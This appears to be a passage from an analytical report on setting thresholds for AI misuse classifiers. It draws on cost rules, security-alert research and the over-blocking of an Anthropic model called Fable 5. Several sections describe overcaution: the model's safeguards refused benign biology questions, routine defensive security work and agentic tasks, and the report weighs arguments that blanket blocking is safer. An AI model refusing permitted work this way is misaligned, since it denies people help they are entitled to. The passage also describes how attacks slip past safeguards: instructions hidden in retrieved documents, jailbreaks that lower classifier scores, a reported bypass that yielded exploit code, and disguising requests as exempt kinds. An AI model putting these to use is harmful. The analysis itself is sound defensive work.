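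The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed's best safeguard, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters, let through 3% of one family of attacks and 19% of another, even though the second had about a thirtieth of the search budget, so a correlation or joint miss rate measured on one family may not hold for another. Attackers can also defeat layers one at a time.

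### Attacks that only some layers can see

Even layers with unrelated errors can stop almost none of some kinds of attack. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate this with invented rates for a chatbot that answers questions from a company's documents. Its three layers are the model's own refusals, an input classifier and an output filter. The last column adds a control designed for the particular attack.

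| Attack | Gets past the model alone | Gets past all three layers | With a specific control added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the user's own prompt | 40% | 6% | |
| Instructions hidden in a retrieved document | 80% | 42% | 4.2% |
| Retrieval of documents the user may not see | 100% | 100% | 2% |

Adding the input classifier and the output filter to the model's own refusals cuts successful direct injections by 85%, but only roughly halves those hidden in documents, mostly because of the output filter. None of the three layers reduces unauthorised retrieval, because the request and the answer can both look normal. The effective control for unauthorised retrieval is to check whether the user has permission to read each document. The effective control for hidden instructions is a separate model with no permissions that reads untrusted documents and passes on only a summary.

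The share of attacks that get through the whole system would depend on the mix of attacks. It would be 6% if they were all direct injections and 49% if they were split evenly among the three kinds.

Even the 6% figure depends on the layers failing independently. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when two layers come from the same family of models, since an input that gets past one may get past the other. It also fails when both layers are weak in the same language. If neither the input classifier nor the output filter works on Telugu written in Latin script, multiplying their English miss rates greatly underestimates the combined miss rate for users in India. A company can find such gaps by measuring the second layer's recall on the first layer's misses separately for each language and type of attack.

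## Setting the threshold from the costs of each error

A second layer can catch attacks that every other layer misses and still do more harm than good if it turns away too many legitimate users for each attack it stops. The best threshold depends on the base rate and on how much harm a false alarm and a missed attack each cause.

### The cost rule

Let c be the cost of a false alarm and H the cost of a missed attack, in the same unit. If a request has probability p of being malicious, flagging it costs (1 − p)c on average and letting it through costs pH. Flagging is cheaper when pH is greater than (1 − p)c, or equivalently when

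p > c / (c + H)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for any choice between two classes. If both errors cost the same, the cut-off is 50%, which also gives the highest accuracy. If a missed attack costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 0.01%, so the system should flag even a request that is 99.9% likely to be harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank declining a large credit card payment that is probably genuine.

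The cut-off rises above 50% when false alarms do more harm than misses. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) gives the example of Gmail, whose users would rather delete some spam than lose an important email. Gmail's developers therefore set the spam filter to misfile only 0.05% of good emails, and accepted that 0.1% of spam would reach the inbox.

Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline. Here, c is how much worse it is to flag a benign request than to pass it, and H is how much worse it is to pass a malicious request than to flag it. If a flagged attacker still gets some help from a weaker model, H includes only the extra harm the stronger model would have made possible.

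The rule also needs a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. A classifier trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign examples gives scores that are far too high for live traffic. Elkan shows how to correct them if only the proportions of the two classes have changed. The correction replaces the base-rate odds in training with those in live traffic. A score of 0.99 from such a classifier means odds of 99 to 1 in training, but about 1 to 101 if 1 live request in 10,000 is malicious. A cut-off probability of 0.01% then corresponds to a score of 0.5.

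### The same rule on the ROC curve

The cost rule applies to one request at a time. Averaged over all traffic, the cost of errors per request is

cost = (1 − π)fc + π(1 − r)H

where π is the base rate, f the false positive rate and r the recall, as before. Lowering the threshold a little raises both f and r. Each small rise in f adds (1 − π)c times that rise to the cost, and each small rise in r saves πH times that rise. At the best threshold the two balance, which happens where the ROC curve has

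slope = ((1 − π)/π) × (c/H)

The slope of the ROC curve at any threshold is the likelihood ratio of a request that scores exactly at that threshold. Multiplying it by the base-rate odds gives the odds that this request is malicious. At the best threshold these odds equal c/H, so the two conditions are the same. Rare attacks or costly false alarms require a steeper slope, and a ROC curve is steepest near its left edge, where the threshold is strict.

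The table below applies the formula to the invented classifier from the discussion of ROC curves, with 100 attacks in a million requests. It gives the total cost of errors as a multiple of the cost of one false alarm.

| Cost of a missed attack | 50% recall, 0.01% false positive rate | 90% recall, 1% false positive rate | 99% recall, 10% false positive rate | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
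| 100 | 5,100 | 11,000 | 100,100 | 999,900 |
| 1,000 | 50,100 | 20,000 | 101,000 | 999,900 |
| 10,000 | 500,100 | 110,000 | 110,000 | 999,900 |
| 100,000 | 5,000,100 | 1,010,000 | 200,000 | 999,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000,100 | 10,010,000 | 1,100,000 | 999,900 |

Of these options, the middle threshold is best if a missed attack is as bad as about 250 to 10,000 false alarms, and the loose one is best if it is as bad as about 10,000 to 900,000. A company therefore needs only a rough estimate of H to choose sensibly between them.

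Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, use the same cost formula for software that detects intrusions. They argue that neither the area under a ROC curve nor the false alarm rate is a sound basis for choosing a detector, because both leave out the costs and the base rate. Their main example resembles a detector from a 1998 test sponsored by the US defence agency DARPA, in which 43 of 660,000 network sessions were intrusion attempts.

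Ulvila and Gaffney assume that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. The detector's best setting then has 72% recall and a false positive rate of 0.015%. That gives about 31 true alarms and 99 false ones, a precision of 24%, which is about half the minimum Axelsson thought a human operator would tolerate. If more than 0.71% of sessions were intrusions, treating every session as an intrusion would have the lowest expected cost.

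The costs also determine how to combine two classifiers. For two such detectors with independent errors, Ulvila and Gaffney find that it is best to raise an alarm only when both flag an event if the base rate is at most 2.5 in a million, and when either flags it if the base rate is higher. At the base rate of the DARPA test, raising an alarm when either flags costs less than a third as much as using one detector alone.

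### Allowing for the other layers

So far H has been the full cost of an attack, as if nothing else could stop it. For a layer among others, let q be the chance that harm follows if this layer lets a malicious request through, although the other layers remain. The expected cost of a miss is then qH, and the cut-off becomes

p > c / (c + qH)

With c = 1 and H = 10,000, the cut-off is 0.01% when the classifier is the only defence (q = 1). It rises to about 0.1% when the other layers would stop nine attacks in ten (q = 0.1). This increase raises the score threshold for the classifier trained on balanced data from 0.5 to about 0.91.

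The relevant value of q is the one for requests near this layer's threshold, which may be well above the average. Suppose the other layers miss 10% of all attacks but 40% of those near this layer's threshold. The right threshold is then 0.025% instead of 0.1%, so a company that assumed the layers' errors were independent would set it too high.

Controls that act only after an answer, such as log review and bans, reduce q only if they stop the attacker before he or she does harm. They may stop a hacker who needs weeks of help in time, but not someone who needed a single answer.

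### The last request flagged and the average one

The cut-off applies to the least suspicious request that a classifier flags, whereas precision is an average over everything it flags, so precision can be much higher than the chance that the least suspicious flagged request is an attack. At its loosest threshold, the invented classifier catches 99 attacks and flags 99,990 benign requests, a precision of about 0.1%. But of the 90,000 requests that it flags at this threshold and not at the middle one, only 9 are attacks, or 0.01%.

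If a missed attack does as much harm as 10,000 false alarms, flagging more requests breaks even when about 0.01% of them are attacks. The extra requests flagged by moving from the middle threshold to the loosest only just meet this rate. The loosest threshold's overall precision is ten times higher, at 0.1%, because it includes the more suspicious requests that the classifier was already flagging at the middle threshold.

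The backstop from the running example shows the same difference. At its loose setting it averages 1,100 false alarms per catch, so it is worthwhile only if qH/c, the value of averting an attack measured in false alarms, exceeds 1,100. The next table gives the backstop's net benefit in the same units.

| Worth of an averted attack | Strict setting: 5 catches, 99 false alarms | Loose setting: 9 catches, 9,899 false alarms |
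|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,901 | −899 |
| 2,000 | 9,901 | 8,101 |
| 10,000 | 49,901 | 80,101 |

In the middle row, the loose setting is better than no backstop but worse than the strict setting, because its last four catches bring 2,450 false alarms each. In the bottom row, the loose setting is clearly the best choice, although more than 99.9% of the flags it adds are wrong. The strict setting has a marginal precision about 50 times as high, but in this row the four extra attacks it misses count as much as 40,000 false alarms, and it avoids only 9,800.

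High precision therefore matters only to the extent that false alarms do harm, and that harm depends mostly on what the system does with a flagged request.

### What a false alarm costs

The values of c below are assumptions, expressed in units of one ordinary refusal. The cut-offs assume that each action prevents harm as bad as 10,000 ordinary refusals.

| Action on a flag | What a false alarm costs | Assumed c | Cut-off |
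|---|---|---|---|
| Run a second classifier | some compute and a short delay | 0.01 | 0.0001% |
| Fall back to a weaker model | a worse answer | 0.2 | 0.002% |
| Refuse | no answer | 1 | 0.01% |
| Send to a human reviewer | staff time and some privacy | 5 | 0.05% |
| Ban the account | every later answer as well | 1,000 | 9% |

A system with several possible actions therefore needs several thresholds. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, has proposed separate thresholds for reviewing requests and for rerouting them.

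The actions also differ in how much harm they prevent. Sending a flagged request to a second classifier prevents harm only if that classifier confirms the flag, while a ban may also stop later attacks. If a fallback is half as bad for legitimate users as a refusal but also prevents only half as much harm, the cut-off is the same for both.

How much a fallback inconveniences a user depends on how it works. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, an Opus model answers most requests that the classifiers block, and the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the flagged message is still in the conversation, switching back may set off the classifier again. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to configure the fallback themselves; otherwise, a blocked request stops.

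A false alarm can also cost the user money. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears. It does so only in biology and two other categories, where it says its false positive rates are lowest.

Interruptions probably do more harm in long tasks than in short questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes Agents' Last Exam, which tests AI agents on long tasks. Evaluators reported that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. The system flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to a weaker model partway through.

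The wording of a refusal also affects how people react to it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Answers that gave general information without usable details drew less than half as many negative reactions as flat refusals. The user's actual motive made hardly any difference. A partial answer to a request near the threshold may therefore lower c considerably, with little loss of safety if the withheld details are the dangerous part.

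Some users respond to refusals by going elsewhere. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used data from LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts.

Restrictions can also damage trust, especially if users feel a company has hidden them. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash among AI researchers over limits on Fable 5, including from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, complained of losing access "in an under the table fashion". A clear notice might reduce the damage from a false alarm.

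Wrongful bans are probably the most harmful false alarms for individual users. Bursztein recommends human review when the stakes are high and the classifier is unsure, and an appeal system to limit the damage from the classifier's mistakes. Both measures reduce c, so a company can justify a lower threshold than it could for automatic, permanent bans.

### Reviewers who stop looking

When people review the flags, a false alarm takes up their time and can also lead them to miss a real attack. The best evidence comes from security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's computers for intrusions. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied 115 million alerts from one such centre at a US supercomputing facility. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% were linked to successful attacks.

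The centre had nine staff. At Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour each, they could examine 864 in an eight-hour day, less than 4% of even the lower figure. In practice, the centre blocked the sources of some alerts automatically. Yang and colleagues also mention the data breach at the US retailer Target, where security software raised alerts before the attack but nobody acted on them.

Suppose reviewers can examine 500 requests a day out of a million. At the invented classifier's strict threshold, they receive 150 flags and find all 50 attacks among them. At the middle threshold, they receive 10,089 flags, of which 90 are attacks. If they pick 500 of these at random, they find between four and five attacks on average. Reviewing the highest scores first would avoid this loss, but the middle threshold would still catch only one or two more attacks than the strict one. Once reviewers are fully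 occupied, precision among the requests they read matters more than recall across all flags.

In their survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) report that analysts who can't keep up with alerts suppress whole classes of them, skim by severity and rely too heavily on the software's own scores. They therefore recommend measuring both the false positive rate and the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision.

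Suppression can also reduce recall for years. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting intrusions. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, for example to ignore a particular program. They added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later.

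An attacker could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name without special privileges, by choosing the right filename. Maintainers were no more likely to remove an exclusion when its rule was the only one covering a type of attack. These figures describe a shared library rather than any one organisation's defences, but a company that keeps adding exceptions to a misuse classifier could open similar gaps.

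However, Yang and colleagues cite interviews with 18 members of such teams, who complained about the number of alerts but not about false positives. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic offer the explanation that most supposed false positives are correct alarms about activity with a legitimate reason. A penetration tester's request for an exploit sets off the same kind of alarm, and information about who is asking may help to clear it. For its Opus 5 models, Anthropic uses signals about how trustworthy an account is, partly to reduce false positives.

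Another remedy is to check the classifier's flags again before they reach reviewers. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands that averaged 99.8% precision and 99.0% recall in testing, but produced far more false positives than expected on live commands. Stamp concluded that such a detector should not send alerts to analysts without another filter.

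### When a missed attack could be catastrophic

If H is large enough, the rule seems to justify blocking everything. For the invented classifier, refusing every request does the least expected harm once a missed attack is worse than about 900,000 false alarms. An engineered pandemic would be far worse than 900,000 unanswered questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses a limited form of this argument. The company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the harm from misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

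But H is the expected harm from one missed request, and hardly any missed requests would lead to a pandemic. Suppose a pandemic is as bad as 100 billion refusals, and one in a million missed requests leads to one. H is then 100,000, and the loose threshold is much better than refusing everything. If the chance is one in 100,000, H is a million and refusing everything is better. Nobody can estimate such a chance to within a factor of ten, so this reply weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

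A stronger reply is that blocking everything is needlessly broad. Suppose again that 4% of a million requests are about biology, including all 100 malicious ones. Refusing every biology request stops the same 100 attacks as refusing all traffic, but causes 39,900 false alarms instead of 999,900. However large H is, the narrower block is better as long as the system can reliably recognise the topic. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) similarly argue in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that restricting what an AI system can do is warranted when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and the restriction can be targeted.

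The same reasoning applies within biology. If a classifier had 99% recall and a 10% false positive rate on these requests, also blocking the biology requests it didn't flag would stop one more attack and turn away about 35,900 more legitimate requests. Anthropic's safety margin is a band of probably benign requests that it blocks on purpose, betting that stopping the attacks among them justifies this kind of trade-off.

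The harm from a wrongful refusal also depends on how much the answer would have benefited the user. Biology answers may be worth much more than average, since the same knowledge can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. If an answer to a legitimate biology question is worth ten ordinary answers, the attack that a refusal might prevent has to be ten times as harmful to justify refusing. Falling back to a weaker model reduces the loss for simple questions, but probably much less for research that needs the stronger model.

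Anthropic replies that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. Broad blocking in biology was better than that delay for everyone who used the model for something else. Biologists would have been better off with a narrower classifier, but Anthropic did not yet have one. This argument therefore supports broad blocking at launch, but it weakens as better classifiers become available.

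Limited review capacity is a good reply only where people examine the flags, because software can refuse any number of requests without staff reading them.

The last reply is that people who are refused too often will switch to models with weaker safeguards, as Kireyev and Vitorino's results suggest. If attackers do the same, blocking them prevents less harm. Suppose H is a million but 99% of blocked attackers would get equally useful help elsewhere. Blocking an attack is then worth only 10,000 false alarms, and refusing everything is no longer close to the best option. This reply is strong for a model no more capable than freely available ones, but weak for Fable 5 in biology if Anthropic is right that the model could give malicious users capabilities they could not find elsewhere.

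## Deliberate over-blocking in Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a developer deliberately accepting low precision. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Only a small group of security and infrastructure organisations could use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 was open to everyone, so it came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

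Anthropic made the classifiers broad so that it could release the model sooner. In biology, it had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. It was no longer sure that this was enough against well-resourced groups, so Fable 5 fell back to Opus on most biology and chemistry requests.

Early tests suggested that recall was high, at least for cyber misuse. When one outside partner sent harmful single-message cyber requests, Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. Participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

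### What a 5% flag rate implies

Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks happened in less than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, that figure includes correct blocks, so it is a ceiling on the disruption to legitimate users and not a false positive rate. It also puts a ceiling on precision, because a classifier can't catch more malicious sessions than there are:

precision ≤ base rate / flag rate

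Suppose 1 session in 10,000 is malicious. If the classifiers flag 5% of sessions, precision is at most 0.0001 / 0.05, or 0.2%. In a million sessions, 50,000 would fall back, and at least 49,900 of those would belong to legitimate users. Lowering the flag rate to 2% would raise the maximum precision to 0.5%.

By the cost rule, 499 false alarms per catch are worthwhile on average if averting an attack is worth more than avoiding 499 unnecessary fallbacks. A serious attack easily meets this condition, since the user still gets an answer from Opus after a fallback. Falling back on the least suspicious requests that the classifiers flag might still not be worthwhile.

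The 5% figure counts sessions in which at least one request triggered a fallback. The 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers++ system counts individual exchanges, so the two figures do not show a hundredfold increase. If every session had 20 requests and flags were independent, flagging 0.26% of requests would affect 5% of sessions. Fable 5's classifiers also covered many more topics than the earlier system.

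The average does not show the large differences between subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small independent test, sent the model 120 harmless exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

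Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The write-up calls the biology blocks a misfire and stresses that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology. With only 15 questions on each subject, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Anthropic had also set out to block almost all biology, so the classifier was probably working as designed, and the write-up's complaint is about the design.

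The zero for computer security is probably due to the textbook style of the questions. The testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, dropped from 93% to 56%.

### The safety margin

In July, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not stop.

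| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, other malware, evading antivirus software | block all |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | allow many, but block a large fraction |
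| Benign use | debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to a break-in | allow |

Much of the safety margin consists of blocked requests from the low-risk category, but it also includes some benign requests. Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Besides catching more harmful requests, a wide margin makes jailbreaks less useful. Suppose, using invented scores, that a request for ransomware scores 0.95, a request to scan a public server scores 0.6, and a jailbreak lowers any score by 0.4. With a threshold of 0.7, the disguised ransomware request scores 0.55 and gets through. With a threshold of 0.3, the classifier blocks that request, and the jailbreak gets only the server scan through, by lowering its score to 0.2. This is roughly what Anthropic means when it says that the jailbreaks reported by the end of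 June reached only the margin.

The categories also change what counts as an error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, stopping a penetration tester who has a client's written permission counts as a correct block. Suppose 2% of sessions involve prohibited or high-risk work, and the classifiers flag all of them plus another 3% of sessions. Precision is then 40% by Anthropic's definition. If a flag is correct only when the user is malicious, and 1 session in 10,000 involves a malicious user, precision is at most 0.2%.

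### Bypass, suspension and return

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

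The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier trained to stop the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how many more. The 99% figure is recall on one known technique, so it is weak evidence of recall on others.

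By Anthropic's account, the new classifier prevented little harm. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said the prompts supported defensive work. If that is right, preventing the harm from this technique alone would hardly justify the extra false alarms under the cost rule. A better justification may be that the fix helped bring the model back, which mattered far more to users than some extra fallbacks.

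The exploit code is harder to reconcile with the claim that the bypass reached only the margin, because Anthropic's July list classes writing exploits as high-risk dual use, which the classifiers are supposed to block. The company's reply depends on what weaker models already provide, since a jailbreak that unlocks nothing more adds little danger.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks works the same way. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating regardless of the other scores. This is a sensible way to estimate the harm from a miss, but the company proposed the scale after the dispute and has an interest in low ratings.

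### The defenders' case

Security researchers complained from the first day. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM X-Force said that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that the system had sent routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later listed incident response and log analysis as benign, so at least some of these blocks were false positives even by the company's own definition.

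In an open letter against the export controls, security leaders called the launch safeguards a "source of humor" among their colleagues, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). After the model returned, Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* objected that the safeguards still triggered on defensive work and made defenders slower than attackers.

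This objection affects how much harm a false alarm does. When a classifier wrongly stops someone from finding a flaw in their own software, an attacker may later exploit that flaw. The benefits of access can be large. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in one version of Firefox.

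The critics also argued that other models could do what Amazon's prompts had unlocked. That weakens the case for blocking such requests. It also weakens the complaint about blocking, because a defender whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 can still find the same flaws. Blocking has the largest benefits and harms on tasks that only the strongest model can do.

Anthropic's best argument is still that the alternative was a later release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that, in practice, the alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it all of the time. A company that launches with a broad classifier and narrows it later gives legitimate users at least as much access, at every date, as one that waits for the narrow classifier.

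But this argument holds only if the company narrows the classifier, and does so as quickly as it would have if the whole launch had depended on it. It also doesn't explain why the margin had to be so wide. Palmiotti's blog post and Lee's log files are evidence that the classifier was imprecise even for a cautious classifier.

### An 85% cut without a recall figure

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the rules in the classifier's constitution to describe exempt, harmless uses in much more detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework should now rarely fall back. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to the newer Opus 5.

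Anthropic gave no recall figure with the 85% cut. A better classifier could produce such a cut, but so could a higher threshold or a narrower definition of harm. Suppose that 40,000 of a million requests are about biology, that 100 of these are malicious, and that the launch classifier flagged all 40,000. An 85% cut leaves 6,000 flags. The table's counts of malicious requests caught are invented to show the difference.

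| Explanation | Malicious requests flagged, of 100 | Precision | Recall under the rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch classifier | 100 | 0.25% | 100% |
| Better classifier | 99 | 1.7% | 99% |
| Higher threshold | 80 | 1.3% | 80% |
| Narrower definition | 79 | 1.3% | 99% |

In the last row, 20 of the malicious requests are of kinds that the new rules allow, and the classifier catches 79 of the other 80. Precision rises at least fivefold in every case, so the rise hardly helps to tell the explanations apart. Even recall would not distinguish a better classifier from a narrower definition unless Anthropic measured it under the old rules.

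Anthropic's description suggests two changes. Detailed exemptions narrow what the classifier should flag, and Anthropic says the classifier has also become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. The company checked that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but that could mean flagging 90% of it or 99.9%.

The loss of recall may still be small. The old classifier blocked even questions about natural selection in giraffes, so many of its flags could be removed safely. The main risk is that attackers will disguise a request as one of the newly exempt kinds, such as a clinical question, much as intruders can exploit exclusions in detection rules. Running the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones, would measure the loss of recall.

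### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, also changed the cyber rules. Anyone could now use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. The classifiers still blocked the same search in compiled programs, because attackers more often have only those. Anthropic's system card reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more frequent blocks than Opus 5 had. The company chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks.

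For cybersecurity, the card does report recall. The classifiers "fully saturate" a test of prohibited and high-risk requests, meaning they flagged essentially all of them. This is reassuring for the kinds of request in the test, but a saturated test can't show whether a narrower margin would have worked equally well, or how well the classifiers detect attacks that aren't in the test.

The card also describes a cascade modelled on Constitutional Classifiers++, but with a first-stage probe that escalates anything related to cybersecurity. The probe therefore detects a topic, as OpenAI's first stage does.

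The current model, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November and keeps strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic describes the blocks as "intentionally broad" on its help page, tells users to expect high fallback rates even in routine cybersecurity work, and advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. It also says that false positive rates are lowest in biology and two other categories, which implies that they are higher in cybersecurity.

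When Fable 5 launched, it quietly gave worse answers to some requests about AI development, Fortune reported. A narrow set of those requests now triggers a visible fallback.

### Verified access

Verification shows who is making a request, which the text alone may not reveal. It splits users into groups with different base rates, so a company can set a separate threshold for each group.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, security teams can apply to a Cyber Verification Program for advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos 5.2 and several other models. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program serves biologists. Verification in one area does not necessarily give access in the other. For example, when it launched Fable 5, Anthropic planned to give some researchers a version without the biology safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on.

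Suppose users send 10,000 requests for high-risk security work, 100 of them malicious. Verified professionals send 8,000 of the legitimate requests, and one malicious request comes from a verified account. If a missed attack is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the cost rule is to flag a request when its likelihood ratio exceeds the number of legitimate requests per malicious one, divided by 10,000.

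| Group | Benign | Malicious | Base rate | Flag if the likelihood ratio exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 9,900 | 100 | 1% | 0.0099 |
| Verified | 8,000 | 1 | 0.012% | 0.8 |
| Not verified | 1,900 | 99 | 5% | 0.0019 |

If the system treats all users as one group, it should answer a request only if a benign user would be about 100 times as likely as a malicious user to write it. Almost no requests for exploits would meet that threshold. For a verified user, it is enough that a benign user would be slightly more likely than a malicious one to write the request. The same classifier can therefore serve most professionals without getting any better at distinguishing benign requests from malicious ones.

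The gain depends on how well verification keeps attackers out. If ten malicious requests came from verified accounts instead of one, the threshold for that group would have to fall from 0.8 to 0.08. Attackers have a strong reason to steal or buy a verified account, since it gives them a more capable model with looser checks. So a company still needs to monitor verified users and verify them again if their behaviour changes.

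People outside the programme may be worse off. Once most professionals have left the general pool, a larger share of the remaining security requests is malicious, and the best threshold for that pool falls to about a fifth of its previous value. Students, hobbyists and independent researchers without an employer to vouch for them would face more false alarms, even though their requests had not changed.

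## Many requests from one user

Some kinds of misuse take many requests. A small group that can't build a biological weapon on its own might have to ask a model hundreds of questions, and a monitor that misses nearly all of them may still flag the group. A classifier with low recall per request can therefore have much higher recall per user. Its false positive rate can also be much higher per user, because harmless users send many requests too.

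### How 5% recall can catch 99.4% of attackers

Ryan Greenblatt made the case for such a monitor in January 2024 in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a post to which Buck Shlegeris contributed. Suppose a biological attack needs 100 answers from a model, and the company can afford to have people read the most suspicious 0.1% of requests. Since hardly any requests are malicious, this is almost the same as a false positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that a skilled attacker gets each request past the monitor 95% of the time, so recall is only 5%. If the misses are independent, the chance that the monitor misses all 100 requests is

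0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

The monitor therefore flags the attacker at least once with probability 99.4%. On average, the first flag comes at the 20th request.

One flag is enough only if somebody acts on it, so Greenblatt's proposal combines the monitor with other measures. The company removes biology from its main model's training data and offers a second model, trained with biology data, to customers who prove their identity, such as with a passport. These customers pay perhaps five times the usual price, which discourages unnecessary use and helps pay for reviewers. Several different AI monitors score each exchange, and biology experts read those with the highest scores. If the experts find an attempt at bioterrorism, the company permanently bans the user and informs the FBI. It also permanently bans users who attempt a jailbreak.

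Greenblatt would have the system refuse or reroute far more requests than people read. In his example, experts read the most suspicious 0.2% of requests, while the system refuses the most suspicious 2% or sends them to a weaker model. However, an attacker who sees a refusal learns which wording failed.

### The harmless user's side

A harmless user who sends 100 requests also gives the monitor 100 chances to raise a flag. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one is

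1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is malicious and everyone sends 100 requests. Among ten million users, the monitor flags 99 of the 100 malicious ones and about 952,000 harmless ones. Only about 0.01% of flagged users are malicious.

A flag on one request multiplies the odds that it is malicious by 50 (0.05/0.001). At least one flag in 100 requests multiplies the odds that the user is malicious by only about 10 (0.994/0.095). More requests give the monitor more chances to catch an attacker, but also more chances to flag an innocent user, so a single flag is weaker evidence against a user.

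In Greenblatt's plan, a flag only sends the exchange to an expert to read, so a precision of 0.01% is mainly a workload problem. Ten million users would produce a million flagged requests, which would take 83,000 hours to read at Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour. A separate biology service with 10,000 customers would produce 1,000 flagged requests, which would take about 83 hours. The plan is much more practical for a small, expensive service than for a general chatbot.

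Rerouting affects many more people. If the system reroutes 2% of harmless requests, 87% of harmless users who send 100 requests will get at least one answer from the weaker model, though the average is only two.

### Recall mistaken for precision

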